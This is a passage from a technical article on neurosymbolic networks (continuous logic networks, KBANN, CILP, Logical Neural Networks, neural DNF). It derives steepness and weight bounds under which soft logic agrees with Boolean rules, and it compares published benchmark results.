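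Every atom in this example still rounds correctly, so testing the atoms one by one would not reveal the fault. Using a single B for all three features would cause the same problem, since a steepness that suits degrees is far too high for beats. Ryan and colleagues let training adjust B and penalize it when it drops below a chosen minimum, but that minimum also depends on the units.

### A bound for a whole formula

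Suppose a formula contains N atoms, counting repeats, and every measurement lies at least a margin m from its cut-off. Let B be the steepness of the comparisons or, if the features have different units, let B·m be the smallest product of steepness and margin. If there is no offset, or if margins are measured from the shifted crossing point, each true atom has a value of at least σ(B·m) and each false atom has a value of at most 1 − σ(B·m), so every atom lies within δ = 1/(1 + e^(B·m)) of its Boolean value.

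These errors add up at worst. NOT leaves an error unchanged. When the inputs of a product AND move from x and y to x′ and y′, the output changes by x(y − y′) + y′(x − x′), and since x and y′ are at most 1, this is no larger than the two input changes together. The Łukasiewicz AND adds its inputs, subtracts 1 and cuts off at 0, so the same limit applies. The ORs inherit it through De Morgan's law. The output of the whole formula is thus within N·δ of the Boolean answer, and it rounds correctly if N·δ is below one half. Solving for the steepness gives

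B·m > ln(2N − 1)

| Atom occurrences | Bound for both families | Sharper bound for product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.61 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 2.94 | 2.63 |
| 100 | 5.29 | 4.97 |

The required B·m grows slowly, increasing by about 2.3 for ten times as many atoms. For the Łukasiewicz family the bound can't be improved, because an AND of N true atoms all exactly at the margin gives 1 − N·δ, which equals 0.5 at the bound. The product family needs a slightly smaller B·m. Its value for a true formula never falls below (1 − δ)^N, which gives the condition B·m > −ln(2^(1/N) − 1) in the last column.

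Some soft ANDs need steeper comparisons. Paulus and colleagues use the product by default but also offer the geometric mean, the Nth root of the product, because its gradients are better scaled. The geometric mean is not a t-norm, and it can put a false conjunction above 0.5, whereas a t-norm errs by putting a true one below 0.5. For example, inputs of 1 and 0.4 give 0.632, although the second condition is false. When one of N inputs is false and the rest are fully true, the geometric mean stays below 0.5 only if the false input is below 2^(−N). The steepness must then satisfy B·m > ln(2^N − 1), which is 6.9 for ten atoms and 69 for a hundred.

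### Applying the bound to the alarm

The alarm has three atoms, so at its original steepness the bound covers patients whose temperature is at least 0.32 degrees from 38, whose pulse is at least 8 beats from 100 and whose oxygen is at least 1.6 points from 92. Neither example patient qualifies. Doubling all three steepness values corrects three of the four wrong verdicts:

| Family | Steepness | Patient A (rule: alarm) | Patient B (rule: no alarm) |
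|---|---|---|---|
| Product | original | 0.457, wrong | 0.623, wrong |
| Product | doubled | 0.609, right | 0.496, right |
| Łukasiewicz | original | 0.360, wrong | 0.761, wrong |
| Łukasiewicz | doubled | 0.566, right | 0.579, wrong |

The bound is sufficient but not necessary. Patient B's oxygen reading has the smallest scaled margin, 0.4, so meeting the bound means multiplying every steepness by about 4. But a factor of 1.97 is enough for the product network, and 2.45 is enough for the Łukasiewicz network.

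Much of this slack comes from treating every atom as if it were as close to the cut-off as the worst one. A tighter test adds up the distances from each of a patient's atoms to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. If the total is below 0.5, both families give the right verdict. At doubled steepness, patient A's distances are 0.269, 0.168 and 0.002, which total 0.439, so both networks get A right. Patient B's total is 0.579, so the test doesn't guarantee the right verdict, and the Łukasiewicz network does get B wrong. For the product family, the designer can instead multiply the atoms together after replacing each false one by 1 minus its value. Patient B's result is 0.731 × 1.000 × 0.690 = 0.504, just above 0.5, so the product network must get B right.

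Guaranteeing agreement with the rule for every possible patient requires a minimum distance between readings and cut-offs. Instruments that measure in fixed steps make this possible. Suppose temperature and oxygen are measured in tenths and pulse in whole beats, and the designer places the cut-offs halfway between readings, at 38.05, 91.95 and 100.5. Every reading is then at least 0.05 degrees, 0.05 points or half a beat from its cut-off. With a steepness above 32.2 per degree, 32.2 per point and 3.22 per beat, the product and Łukasiewicz networks agree with the rule on every reading the instruments can produce. However, this steepness makes training harder. For a patient at 39.0 degrees, the slope of the temperature atom drops from about 0.03 to about 2 × 10⁻¹².

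Changing the curve can also provide a guarantee. Paulus and colleagues include step replacements made of polynomial pieces, which reach exactly 0 and exactly 1 outside a finite band. In their libraries, the band extends 5/B on either side of the cut-off. If all of a patient's measurements lie outside it, every atom has a value of exactly 0 or 1, so every connective matches the truth table however many atoms the rule has. The sigmoid bound requires a larger distance from the cut-off than 5/B only for rules with 75 or more atoms, and the polynomial curves have zero slope outside the band.

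### The soundness and completeness theorem

Ryan and colleagues give a different kind of guarantee, which involves no margin. It covers formulas that combine comparisons between arithmetic expressions using AND, OR and NOT, without quantifiers such as "for all" or "there exists". Completeness means that every such formula has a corresponding CLN with outputs between 0 and 1. Soundness is the result described earlier, that the output at each input tends to the formula's truth value. With an offset, this limit requires ε to shrink to 0 while B·ε grows without bound.

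The limit holds for each input separately, so any fixed setting can still give the wrong result for inputs near a cut-off. With an offset, "t above u" is true at t = u + ε/2, but its soft value is below 0.5. Without an offset, a single atom avoids such errors, but a product AND of two atoms can be wrong because two measurements barely above their cut-offs give a value near 0.25. A high enough steepness prevents these errors only if the inputs stay a minimum distance from the cut-offs, as whole-number program variables often do. If a formula compares only whole-number expressions, an offset of 0.5 and a steepness above 2·ln(2N − 1) make the product and Łukasiewicz networks exact.

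The theorem also requires the t-norm to give a positive output for two positive inputs, which rules out Łukasiewicz, but this requirement appears to be unnecessary. The proof uses it once, for a formula of the form "F₁ or F₂" whose soft value tends to 1. Let c₁ and c₂ be the limits of the two parts. Then T(1 − c₁, 1 − c₂) = 0, and Ryan and colleagues use the condition to conclude that c₁ or c₂ equals 1. But the proof works from smaller formulas to larger ones, so it has already shown that each limit is either 0 or 1. The limits cannot both be 0, because T(1, 1) = 1, so at least one must be 1 even without the condition.

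Continuity gives the same result more directly. As steepness grows, every atom tends to its Boolean value, a continuous connective preserves limits, and all t-norms agree with the truth table on inputs of 0 and 1. The ln(2N − 1) bound confirms this for Łukasiewicz and also shows how fast the output converges. The argument does require continuity, because the drastic product, which returns 0 unless one input is exactly 1, stays at 0 for every finite steepness even when both inputs tend to 1.

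The condition does matter to anyone who uses the converse of the theorem and takes an output of 1 to mean that the formula holds. A Łukasiewicz OR of three false atoms, each at 0.4, is exactly 1. A product OR can't reach 1 unless one of its inputs does, but ten false atoms at 0.49 bring it to 0.999. So in either family, a training loss near zero doesn't prove that the formula is true on the training data.

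In a second theorem, Ryan and colleagues prove that, for an AND of linear equations with learnable coefficients, every local minimum of the training loss is global if raising one input of the t-norm always raises the output when the other input is positive. The product meets this condition, but the minimum and the Łukasiewicz AND don't. The result is weaker than it sounds because the proof works by shrinking all the coefficients of an equation together, and a network can shrink them to 0, leaving the equation 0 = 0, which holds for any data. The successor system described below prevents this by fixing the length of the coefficient vector at 1, but the proof then no longer applies.

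### Learning loop invariants

The theorems support a practical system, CLN2INV, which finds loop invariants for proving programs correct. One of its example programs starts with t = 10 and u = 0. Each pass of the loop subtracts 1 from t and adds 2 to u, and the loop stops when t reaches 0. To prove that u ends at 20, a verifier needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start, remains true after each pass and implies the result at the end. Here the invariant is 2t + u = 20.

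CLN2INV runs the program on random permitted inputs and records the variables at every pass. It then builds template formulas with unknown coefficients, compiles each into a CLN and trains it to output 1 on all recorded states. Finally, it converts the trained coefficients into an ordinary formula and gives it to the solver Z3, which either proves that the formula meets the three requirements or finds a case that breaks one.

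Ryan and colleagues tested CLN2INV on Code2Inv, a collection of 133 small C programs. They removed nine that no invariant could prove correct, because some permitted inputs lead to a wrong final result. CLN2INV solved the other 124 in 1.1 seconds on average. With a limit of one hour per problem, LoopInvGen, a tool that searches for combinations of logical clauses, solved 104, and a reinforcement learning system, also called Code2Inv, solved 90. On 12 harder problems that Ryan and colleagues designed, CLN2INV took less than 20 seconds each, while the other two ran out of time.

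With only fixed templates and no training, the system still solved 91 of the 124, so the other 33 needed learned coefficients. The choice of connectives mattered little. All three families needed about 966 training steps on a test formula with AND. On one with OR, the product family needed 984, Gödel 1,074 and Łukasiewicz 1,221.

The experiments provide almost no evidence about the 0.5 threshold, because CLN2INV never rounds the network's output. It uses the soft comparisons to find coefficients and relies on the solver for correctness. Ryan and colleagues also replace the theorem's two-sigmoid equality with a bell curve, exp(−(t − u)²/(2s²)), which peaks at 1 when t equals u. With a 0.5 threshold, this curve would accept any t within about 1.18·s of u.

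### Why the successor dropped the sigmoid for inequalities

The sigmoid worked poorly for learning inequalities. Suppose the recorded values of x run from 3 to 9 and the template is "x at least b". The most informative bound is b = 3. But the training data contain only states that occur, and the loss is lowest when the sigmoid's values are near 1. Lowering b raises the sigmoid for every sample, so training drifts towards bounds such as "x at least −100", which are true but useless.

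In *Learning Nonlinear Loop Invariants with Gated Continuous Logic Networks* (Yao, Ryan and colleagues, 2020), the replacement is a curve that peaks at the bound and falls away on both sides. The soft value of "t at least u" is

c₁² / ((t − u)² + c₁²) if t is below u

c₂² / ((t − u)² + c₂²) otherwise

When c₁ is small and c₂ is large, the curve drops steeply below the bound and gently above it. Yao and colleagues use c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 50. With these values, the samples from 3 to 9 all score at least 0.98 for the bound b = 3, but less than 0.2 for b = −100.

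This curve suits learning but can't serve as an atom with a 0.5 threshold, because it exceeds 0.5 only between u − c₁ and u + c₂. If the alarm used it for "pulse at least 100" with the same constants, a pulse of 99.5 would score 0.80 and count as true, and a pulse of 160 would score 0.41 and count as false.

Yao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a trained inequality ends up within c₁/√3 of a bound that holds for all samples and touches at least one. One condition is that c₁·c₂ must be at least 8√n·l², where n is the number of samples and l is the length of the longest sample, viewed as a vector. Their experiments don't meet this condition. They rescale every sample to length 10, so c₁·c₂ would have to be at least 800 even with a single sample, but it is 50. In practice the system again relies on the solver, Z3, which returns a counterexample when a bound is too tight. The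 system then adds the counterexample to the data and trains again.

The other main change is to the connectives. A gated AND gives each input x a learnable gate g between 0 and 1 and replaces x with 1 + g(x − 1). When g = 1, x is unchanged, and when g = 0, it becomes 1, which has no effect on an AND. The network can therefore learn which conditions belong in the formula, so the designer no longer has to supply a template. Yao and colleagues prove that the extracted formula matches the network in the limit if every gate is exactly 0 or 1. They keep the original theorem's condition on positive inputs, which neither theorem needs.

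The gated network, G-CLN, solved 26 of 27 programs that need polynomial invariants, while an earlier tool, NumInv, solved 23. G-CLN took 53.3 seconds on average. Z3 can't handle greatest common divisors, so Yao and colleagues checked four of the programs by hand. G-CLN also solved all 124 valid Code2Inv problems. On six test problems with 20 random starts each, it reached a solution 97.5 per cent of the time, and the original CLN did so 58.3 per cent of the time.

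None of these figures isolates the effect of the new curve. Yao and colleagues credit the gain in stability to the gates and regularisation. They tested versions with components removed, but none that kept the sigmoid. Those tests do show how much the scale of the samples matters, since G-CLN solved one problem out of 27 without rescaling.

### Later work

*BNSynth* (Raja, Samuel and colleagues, 2022) reuses the gated connectives to find compact Boolean functions, for example to repair a circuit. Its inputs are already 0 or 1, so it has no comparisons to soften. On seven circuit benchmarks, its functions had on average less than a third as many clauses as those from Manthan, a leading tool, but BNSynth usually took longer and doesn't yet scale to large problems.

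GradSAT, which Zhang (2026) presents in *Accelerating Floating-Point Satisfiability Solving via Gradient Normalization*, uses gradients but not soft truth values to search for numbers that satisfy a formula. It gives "e at most e′" a loss of max(0, e − e′)², which is exactly 0 when the comparison holds. An OR multiplies the losses of its parts and an AND adds them. A total loss of 0 then means that the formula is true, so the method needs neither a steepness setting nor a 0.5 threshold. "Not equal" is the exception, because its loss, exp(−γ(e − e′)²), never quite reaches 0.

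Units are a problem in this design too, because a clause about large quantities can have a gradient that outweighs all the others. GradSAT rebalances the clause weights at every step and finishes with an exact search at the level of individual bits. In a suite of large formulas, it solved 24 of the 26 that have a solution, within 20 minutes each, while the best exact solvers solved 19. StageSAT, whose exact search GradSAT also uses, solved 24 as well, so the reweighting made solving faster (105 seconds on average against 208) but didn't increase the number of formulas solved.

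Language models have overtaken CLN2INV at its original task. In *Loop Invariant Generation*, Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) paired OpenAI's reasoning models with Z3 and reported invariants for all 133 Code2Inv programs, in 14 to 55 seconds on average depending on the model. That count includes the nine programs Ryan and colleagues removed. No invariant can prove a result that some permitted run violates, so the two groups can't have checked the same conditions for those nine.

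For a broader comparison, *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CLOVER, a system that queries a language model about one branch of a loop at a time and uses a solver to check the combined result.

| Test set | Programs | CLN2INV | CLOVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic | 316 | 211 | 311 |
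| Nonlinear arithmetic | 50 | 0 | 44 |
| Loops that switch between branches | 54 | 1 | 35 |

CLN2INV was by far the fastest tool on the linear programs, averaging 0.6 seconds against CLOVER's 52. It solved none of the nonlinear programs, but that is weak evidence about soft comparisons in general, because Wang and colleagues did not test G-CLN, the version built for such programs. CLN2INV also found only one of the 54 invariants for loops that switch between branches. That failure is harder to explain, because these invariants join a different condition for each branch with OR, and the completeness theorem shows that a CLN can represent this form.

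## Writing a rule into the weights of ordinary neurons

CLN2INV and its relatives compute AND and OR with purpose-built functions, while an older approach uses ordinary neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results, subtracts a bias and applies a sigmoid. A designer can choose the weights and bias so that the neuron behaves like a logic gate. Riegel (2021), in *Neural=Symbolic*, traces the idea to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, whose 1943 neuron used a hard step instead of a sigmoid. With a hard step, "p and q" is the test p + q > 1.5, and "p or q" is the test p + q > 0.5. Both tests are correct whenever p and q are exactly 0 or 1. With a sigmoid, each neuron's output only comes close to 0 or 1, and the next neuron adds up the errors of all its inputs.

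### KBANN's recipe

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, present KBANN, a method that turns a set of rules into a neural network and then trains the network on examples. Each AND and each OR becomes one neuron. A condition that should be true has a weight of ω, and a condition under a NOT has a weight of −ω. The biases are

AND of P positive conditions: (P − ½)ω

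OR: ω/2

Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4, which they found works well. An AND of B, C, D and "not E" then has a bias of 10. If B, C and D are 1 and E is 0, the total is 12 − 10 = 2, and the neuron outputs σ(2) = 0.881. If exactly one condition fails, the total is −2 and the output is 0.119.

A rule that mixes AND with OR usually needs several neurons. In Towell and Shavlik's example, a conclusion follows from conditions 1, 2 and 3 together, or from 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. If all seven fed a single neuron with equal weights, any bias that allowed 1, 2 and 3 to activate it would also allow 1, 3, 4 and 7 to do so, which satisfy neither AND. KBANN therefore gives each AND its own neuron and combines their outputs in an OR neuron. In the alarm, one neuron computes "fever and fast pulse", and a second combines its output with the oxygen atom.

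With a 0.5 threshold, a single KBANN neuron agrees with a Łukasiewicz connective, since both ANDs exceed 0.5 exactly when their P inputs add up to more than P − ½. As expected, then, KBANN gets both example patients wrong. Patient A scores 0.370 and gets no alarm, while patient B scores 0.742 and gets one. Doubling ω to 8 moves the scores to 0.103 and 0.764, even further from the right answers. Larger weights push each neuron's output closer to 0 or 1 but don't change which sums count as true, so when the atoms are this soft, the comparisons themselves have to be steeper.

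### Where a weight of 4 fails

Even with atoms of exactly 0 or 1, errors can build up between layers. Suppose an AND combines the outputs of five other AND neurons whose conditions all hold. Each input is 0.881, so the sum is 4.404. This is less than the required 4.5, so the neuron outputs 0.405, which rounds to false even though the rule is true. An OR has the opposite problem. If five ANDs each fail by one condition, each outputs 0.119, and their sum of 0.596 is enough to make the OR round to true.

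| Neuron | ω = 4 | ω = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| AND, all conditions exactly met | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| AND, one condition fails | 0.119 | 0.018 |
| AND of five true ANDs | 0.405, wrong | 0.964 |
| OR of five ANDs that each fail by one condition | 0.595, wrong | 0.036 |

When the atoms are exact, each neuron in the first layer is within 1/(1 + e^(ω/2)) of its Boolean value. A second-layer neuron with n such inputs rounds correctly if their errors add up to less than one half, which means

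ω > 2·ln(2n − 1)

This is the earlier bound for sigmoid comparisons, with steepness ω and a margin of one half. A weight of 4 is safe for up to four inputs, and a weight of 8 for up to 27.

More layers need larger weights. If ANDs of five inputs feed further ANDs of five inputs, with ω = 8 and every atom true, the outputs of successive layers are 0.982, 0.964, 0.928, 0.751 and 0.003, so the fifth layer's output is close to 0 when it should be close to 1. This rule is extreme because it amounts to one AND of 3,125 conditions. Layers that alternate between AND and OR weaken the signal less, because an OR needs only one strong input. With ω = 10, true values stay above 0.97 at any depth if no neuron has more than five inputs.

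Towell and Shavlik claim that a newly built network makes the same classifications as its rules. Their informal argument assumes the signals entering a neuron are close to 0 or 1. For full proofs, they refer to Towell (1991), *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks*. The argument works if "close" means the total error stays below one half. But a weight of 4 doesn't guarantee this, so a valid proof must also limit the number of inputs or require a larger weight.

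### Checking the claim on KBANN's own rules

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on two sets of rules about DNA, which they treat as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. One set describes promoters, short sequences that come before genes. A sequence is a promoter if it has the right "contact" and "conformation", and contact requires a match in each of two regions. The rules give four alternative patterns for each region and four for the conformation.

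For these rules, the claim holds at ω = 4. Calculating the network's outputs before KBANN adds its small random changes to the weights gives a score of at least 0.547 for every sequence that satisfies the rules and at most 0.477 for every other sequence. A 0.5 threshold therefore classifies them all correctly, but the margin is narrow, and a fifth pattern in one group could be enough to produce a false match.

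The claim fails for the other set of rules, which finds splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA. For one kind of junction, the rule requires a nine-letter pattern and no "stop" triplet (TAA, TAG or TGA) at three nearby positions. Two places in the pattern accept either of two letters, so each has its own OR neuron. The sequence TCAAGGTAAGT, starting five letters before the junction, matches the pattern and has no stop triplet at the positions checked, so the rule classifies it as a junction.

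If every neuron uses a weight of ω = 4, the network's answer doesn't match the rule's. Four of the nine stop rules fail by a single letter, and together they raise the stop neuron to 0.487. The two OR neurons for the flexible letters output 0.881 each instead of 1. The junction neuron receives 7 + 2 × 0.881 − 0.487 = 8.275, which is below the required 8.5, so it outputs 0.289. With ω = 8, it outputs 0.970, which matches the rule.

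A larger weight makes training harder because the sigmoid's slope shrinks as its output approaches 1, from 0.105 at an output of 0.881 to 0.018 at 0.982. Towell and Shavlik already see a problem at ω = 4, since KBANN networks start out with confident answers, which standard training barely corrects even when they are wrong. They replace the usual squared error with cross-entropy, a loss that cancels the slope for the output neuron but not for neurons in earlier layers.

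### The DNA tests

The promoter data contain 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. Towell and Shavlik trained on 105 sequences, tested on the remaining one and repeated this for every sequence. They ran this procedure with 11 orderings of the data and 10 sets of initial weights. They then averaged the outputs of the 10 networks and applied a threshold of 0.5 to the average. For splice junctions, they mostly used 1,000 of 3,190 examples and held out a tenth at a time.

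The original rules performed poorly. The promoter rules rejected all 106 sequences, so they were right only on the 53 that weren't promoters. The splice-junction rules classified 61 per cent of examples correctly, but recognised only 40 per cent of one kind of junction and 3 per cent of the other. Training improved accuracy considerably. With 80 training examples, KBANN's error on promoters was 7.5 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent for FOCL, a system that revises logical rules directly.

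The rules helped most when data were scarce. With few examples, KBANN's error was about 20 percentage points lower than a standard network's on both problems. With the largest training sets, its error was about four points lower on promoters but two points higher on splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik also trained networks with KBANN's structure but random weights. These did worse than KBANN, so the structure alone doesn't explain the advantage.

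These results measure accuracy, and on promoters good accuracy required the network to abandon its original verdicts. A designer who wants to keep the rules can use a penalty that Towell and Shavlik propose but leave out of the reported tests:

λ · Σ (ω − ω_init)² / (1 + (ω − ω_init)²)

Here ω_init is a weight's initial value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight that moves by 1 adds 0.5λ to the penalty, and one that moves by 3 adds 0.9λ. No weight can add more than λ, however far it moves. The penalty therefore favours large changes to a few weights over small changes to many, which keeps most of the network readable but doesn't protect any particular rule.

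Missing rules make the problem worse. In an abstract listed by the University of Wisconsin Machine Learning Research Group, David Opitz and Jude Shavlik warn that training can corrupt correct rules when the rule set is incomplete. KBANN can't add neurons during training, so it can only make up for a missing rule by changing its existing rules. Their extension, TopGen, adds neurons where the network appears to need them.

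Towell and Shavlik (1993) acknowledge the need for near-Boolean neurons more openly in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. Their method for reading rules out of a trained network assumes that every neuron's output is close to 0 or 1. To push outputs toward these values, they multiply the sigmoid's slope by at least 5 and retrain the biases. For a neuron with KBANN's original weights, a slope of 5 has the same effect as raising ω from 4 to 20.

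### CILP computes the weight from the rules

A later system, CILP (Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming), calculates how large the weights must be. *Fast relational learning using bottom clause propositionalization with artificial neural networks* (França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez, 2013) gives its equations. CILP's values run from −1 for false to 1 for true, and its sigmoid is stretched to the same range. The designer chooses a minimum activation, A_min, between 0 and 1. Values of at least A_min count as true, and values of at most −A_min count as false. The weights must keep every neuron's activation from falling between −A_min and A_min.

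Let n be the largest number of inputs to any AND or OR in the rules. With the default slope of 1, the weight W must satisfy

W ≥ 2·ln((1 + A_min)/(1 − A_min)) / (n(A_min − 1) + A_min + 1)

An AND of k conditions has a bias of ½(1 + A_min)(k − 1)W, and an OR of k conditions has the same bias with a minus sign. For the AND, this is halfway between the smallest total input that should count as true and the largest that should count as false.

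With five inputs and an A_min of 0.8, the numerator is 2·ln 9 = 4.39 and the denominator is 0.8, so W must be at least 5.49. If W = 5.5, the AND's bias is 3.6W. The weakest true case has all five inputs at 0.8. Their weighted sum is 4W, so subtracting the bias leaves 0.4W = 2.2, and the neuron outputs 0.80. The strongest false case has four inputs at 1 and one at −0.8. Their weighted sum is 3.2W, which leaves −0.4W = −2.2 and gives an output of −0.80. Both outputs are outside the gap, as the inputs were, so the same calculation applies to the next layer and the guarantee holds at any depth.

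A step from false to true is twice as large on this scale as on KBANN's, so a W of 5.5 corresponds to an ω of 11. Raising A_min to 0.9 lowers the bound on the weight to 4.21, because cleaner inputs leave more room between the true and false cases. As A_min falls towards 0.667, the required weight grows without limit, and below 0.667 no weight works.

França and colleagues found that weights of this size could make the sigmoid's slope too small for training. CILP++, their extension of CILP, therefore divides each layer's weights and biases by the largest weight in the network and by the square root of the number of neurons in the previous layer. They write that this keeps the background knowledge intact. But rescaling leaves the initial weights far below CILP's bound.

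For example, suppose five rules with five different conditions each support the same conclusion, so there are 25 inputs. With A_min at 0.8, rescaling reduces the weights of the AND neurons from 5.5 to 0.2. If one condition fails in each rule, each AND neuron outputs −0.06 instead of at most −0.8. The OR neuron's bias is set for much stronger negative inputs, so the OR neuron outputs 0.63 when it should output at most −0.8. That output lies in the gap between true and false, and a threshold at zero would wrongly make it true. Training may correct this, but the network no longer follows its rules when training starts. CILP++ reached 92.41 per cent accuracy on the promoter data, compared with 92.48 per cent for CILP, so losing the guarantee did little harm to accuracy there.

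### Logical Neural Networks constrain training

CILP's bound applies to the initial weights, and training can change them to any value. *Logical Neural Networks* (Riegel, Gray and colleagues, 2020) instead restricts the weights that training can produce. In a Logical Neural Network (LNN), each neuron stands for one atom or connective in a formula. It holds a lower and an upper bound on a soft truth value, so it can represent "unknown". A value above a threshold α counts as true and one below 1 − α counts as false, where α must be greater than 0.5.

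Riegel's slides state the conditions for an AND neuron with weights w₁, …, wₙ and bias θ. Its activation function must leave α and 1 − α unchanged. The simplest choice is a clamped linear function, which returns the total itself but cuts it off at 0 and 1. The constraints are

α·Σw − θ ≥ α

Σw − α·wᵢ − θ ≤ 1 − α, for every input i

The first line requires the output to be true when every input is at α, the lowest value that counts as true. The second requires the output to be false when input i is at 1 − α, the highest value that counts as false, and all the other inputs are fully true. A neuron that meets both requirements gives the correct output whenever every input is clearly true or clearly false.

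The constraints can only be met if α is high enough. With n equal weights w, subtracting the second line from the first gives

w·((n + 1)α − n) ≥ 2α − 1

The right side is positive because α is above 0.5, so the bracket must be positive too. This requires

α > n/(n + 1)

For two inputs, α must be above 2/3. At α = 0.75, the smallest possible weight is 2 and the bias is 2.25. Inputs of 0.75 and 0.75 then return 0.75, and inputs of 1 and 0.25 return 0.25. Unequal weights lead to the same limit on α, as shown by subtracting the constraints for each input separately and adding the n results.

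CILP has the same limit on a different scale. Its weight bound requires n(A_min − 1) + A_min + 1 to be positive, so A_min must exceed (n − 1)/(n + 1). Converting from the −1 to 1 scale to the 0 to 1 scale turns A_min into (1 + A_min)/2, and the limit becomes n/(n + 1). For five inputs, CILP's weights became infinite at an A_min of 0.667, which is 5/6, or 0.833, on the 0 to 1 scale.

Strict constraints also prevent an LNN from learning that a condition is irrelevant, because no weight can reach 0. Riegel solves this by adding a slack sᵢ to the right side of the second constraint, which becomes 1 − α + sᵢ. In the alarm's AND with α = 0.9, suppose pulse turns out not to matter. A slack of 0.9 on the pulse input allows a pulse weight of 0, a temperature weight of 1 and a bias of 0, so the neuron returns the temperature atom. A penalty on sᵢ·wᵢ encourages training either to keep a condition and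 obey its constraint or to drop the condition. If all the slacks are large, an LNN neuron becomes an ordinary unconstrained neuron and loses its guarantee.

Riegel and colleagues also offer a "tailored" activation function that adapts to the weights, so that training needs no constraints. For an OR, the function is piecewise linear. It passes through 1 − α when every input is barely false, and through α when the input with the largest weight is barely true and the rest are 0. With n equally weighted inputs, these two points are in the right order only if α exceeds n/(n + 1), so the limit on α remains.

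The LNN experiments mostly test logical inference and provide little evidence about values near the threshold. On a benchmark of 14 queries about a simulated university, the system found all the correct answers and no wrong ones. It also proved all 25 problems that remained after Riegel and colleagues started with a set of 937 and removed those with features that LNNs didn't support. In a learning test on rules about smoking and friendship, they set α to 1, the strictest possible value.

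### Why 0.5 cannot serve between layers

The limit applies to any increasing activation function, not only the clamped linear one. Suppose a neuron computing AND on two inputs had to treat values above 0.5 as true and values below it as false. Inputs of (0.6, 0.6) should then give true, while (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) should give false. The two false cases average 0.7 on each input, so with positive weights at least one of them has a larger weighted sum than the true case. An increasing activation function can't reverse that order, however steep it is. The minimum avoids the problem because it isn't a function of a weighted sum.

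The table shows how close to 1 a true input must be when false inputs are equally close to 0. KBANN's bias is stricter than necessary because it is set for true inputs of exactly 1. CILP and LNN can reach the lower limit because they adjust the bias to the chosen threshold. The last column restates that limit for sigmoid atoms, whose steepness times margin must exceed ln n.

| Inputs n | KBANN: above 1 − 1/(2n) | CILP and LNN: above n/(n + 1) | Steepness × margin for CILP and LNN |
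|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.833 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.950 | 0.909 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.952 | 3.00 |

A user can still read the final output at 0.5. If every atom is at least α or at most 1 − α, and the weights keep every neuron's output outside the gap between those two values, any threshold within the gap gives the same verdict. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs inside the gap. In the alarm, each neuron has two inputs, so the guarantee applies only if the temperature is more than 0.14 degrees from its cut-off, the pulse more than 3.5 beats and the oxygen reading more than 0.7 points. Both example patients have at least one reading closer than that.

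These distances are less than half those needed under the Łukasiewicz bound for the same alarm, but reaching them takes very large weights. At a threshold just above 2/3, reducing the required margin even slightly raises the weights sharply. An LNN neuron with two inputs needs a weight of at least 1.14 at α = 0.9, 2 at α = 0.75 and 4 at α = 0.7.

### Neural DNF networks move the bias during training

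Any Boolean rule can be written in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs in which NOT applies only to atoms. The alarm rule already has this form. A neural DNF network learns such rules with one layer of AND neurons followed by one layer of OR neurons. Values run from −1 to 1, and the activation function is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). An output above 0 counts as true, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

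The network calculates each neuron's bias from its weights. The amount it adds to the weighted sum is

AND: δ·(max|w| − Σ|w|)

OR: −δ·(max|w| − Σ|w|)

A negative weight stands for NOT, and a weight of 0 removes an input. Training starts with δ near 0 and gradually raises it to 1, which is called annealing. With five equally weighted conditions, a neuron at δ = 0 computes a majority vote. At δ = 0.5, the AND neuron needs four of the five conditions to hold, and at δ = 1 it needs all five.

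Starting at δ = 1 would make learning very slow. An AND neuron with 20 weights of 0.5 would have a bias of −9.5, so the slope of tanh would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸ when about half its inputs are true. At δ = 0.1 the bias is −0.95 and the slope is 0.45, so the neuron can learn which inputs matter before it has to act as a strict AND.

At δ = 1, the neuron is exactly a Boolean AND if its inputs are exactly −1 or 1 and its non-zero weights all have the same size w. When every condition holds, the weighted sum is Σ|w|, and adding the bias brings it to w, which is positive. Each failed condition lowers the total by 2w, so one failure brings it to −w. The same argument applies to OR with the signs reversed.

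To extend the equivalence to the whole network, the values passed between the layers must be close enough to −1 or 1. An AND that holds outputs tanh(w), and one that fails by a single condition outputs −tanh(w). An OR of n such failures stays false only if

w > ½·ln(2n − 1)

This is the same condition as KBANN's, because a neural DNF neuron with weight w is a rescaled KBANN neuron with ω = 4w. A weight of 1 therefore fails with five inputs, as KBANN's weight of 4 does. A weight of 6 is enough for more than 80,000 inputs. Alternatively, a user can round the AND neurons' outputs to −1 or 1 before they reach the OR, which makes the equivalence exact for any positive weight.

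Trained weights are rarely equal, and unequal weights can encode a different rule from the one they appear to show. For example, an AND neuron with weights of 3, 1 and 1 on A, B and C has a bias of 3 − 5 = −2. If A and B are true and C is false, the total is 3 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 1, so the output is true. If only A is true, the total is −1, and if A is false, the total is at most −3. The neuron therefore computes "A and (B or C)". Setting all three weights to the same size would change this to "A and B and C". Splitting the neuron into "A and B" and "A and C" keeps the rule it learned.

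Neural DNF-MT, published in 2025, adapts the design to reinforcement learning, where a network learns to choose actions by trial and error. In tests, the model performed about as well as black-box networks, and its policies could also be written as logic programs. Its output layer replaces tanh with a function that converts the neurons' totals into probabilities that add up to 1, then doubles each probability and subtracts 1. An action therefore counts as true at the zero threshold only if its probability is above 0.5. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the outputs are −0.2, −0.3 and −0.5, so no action counts as true, although a user could still pick the most probable one.

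## Reading soft truth values as probabilities

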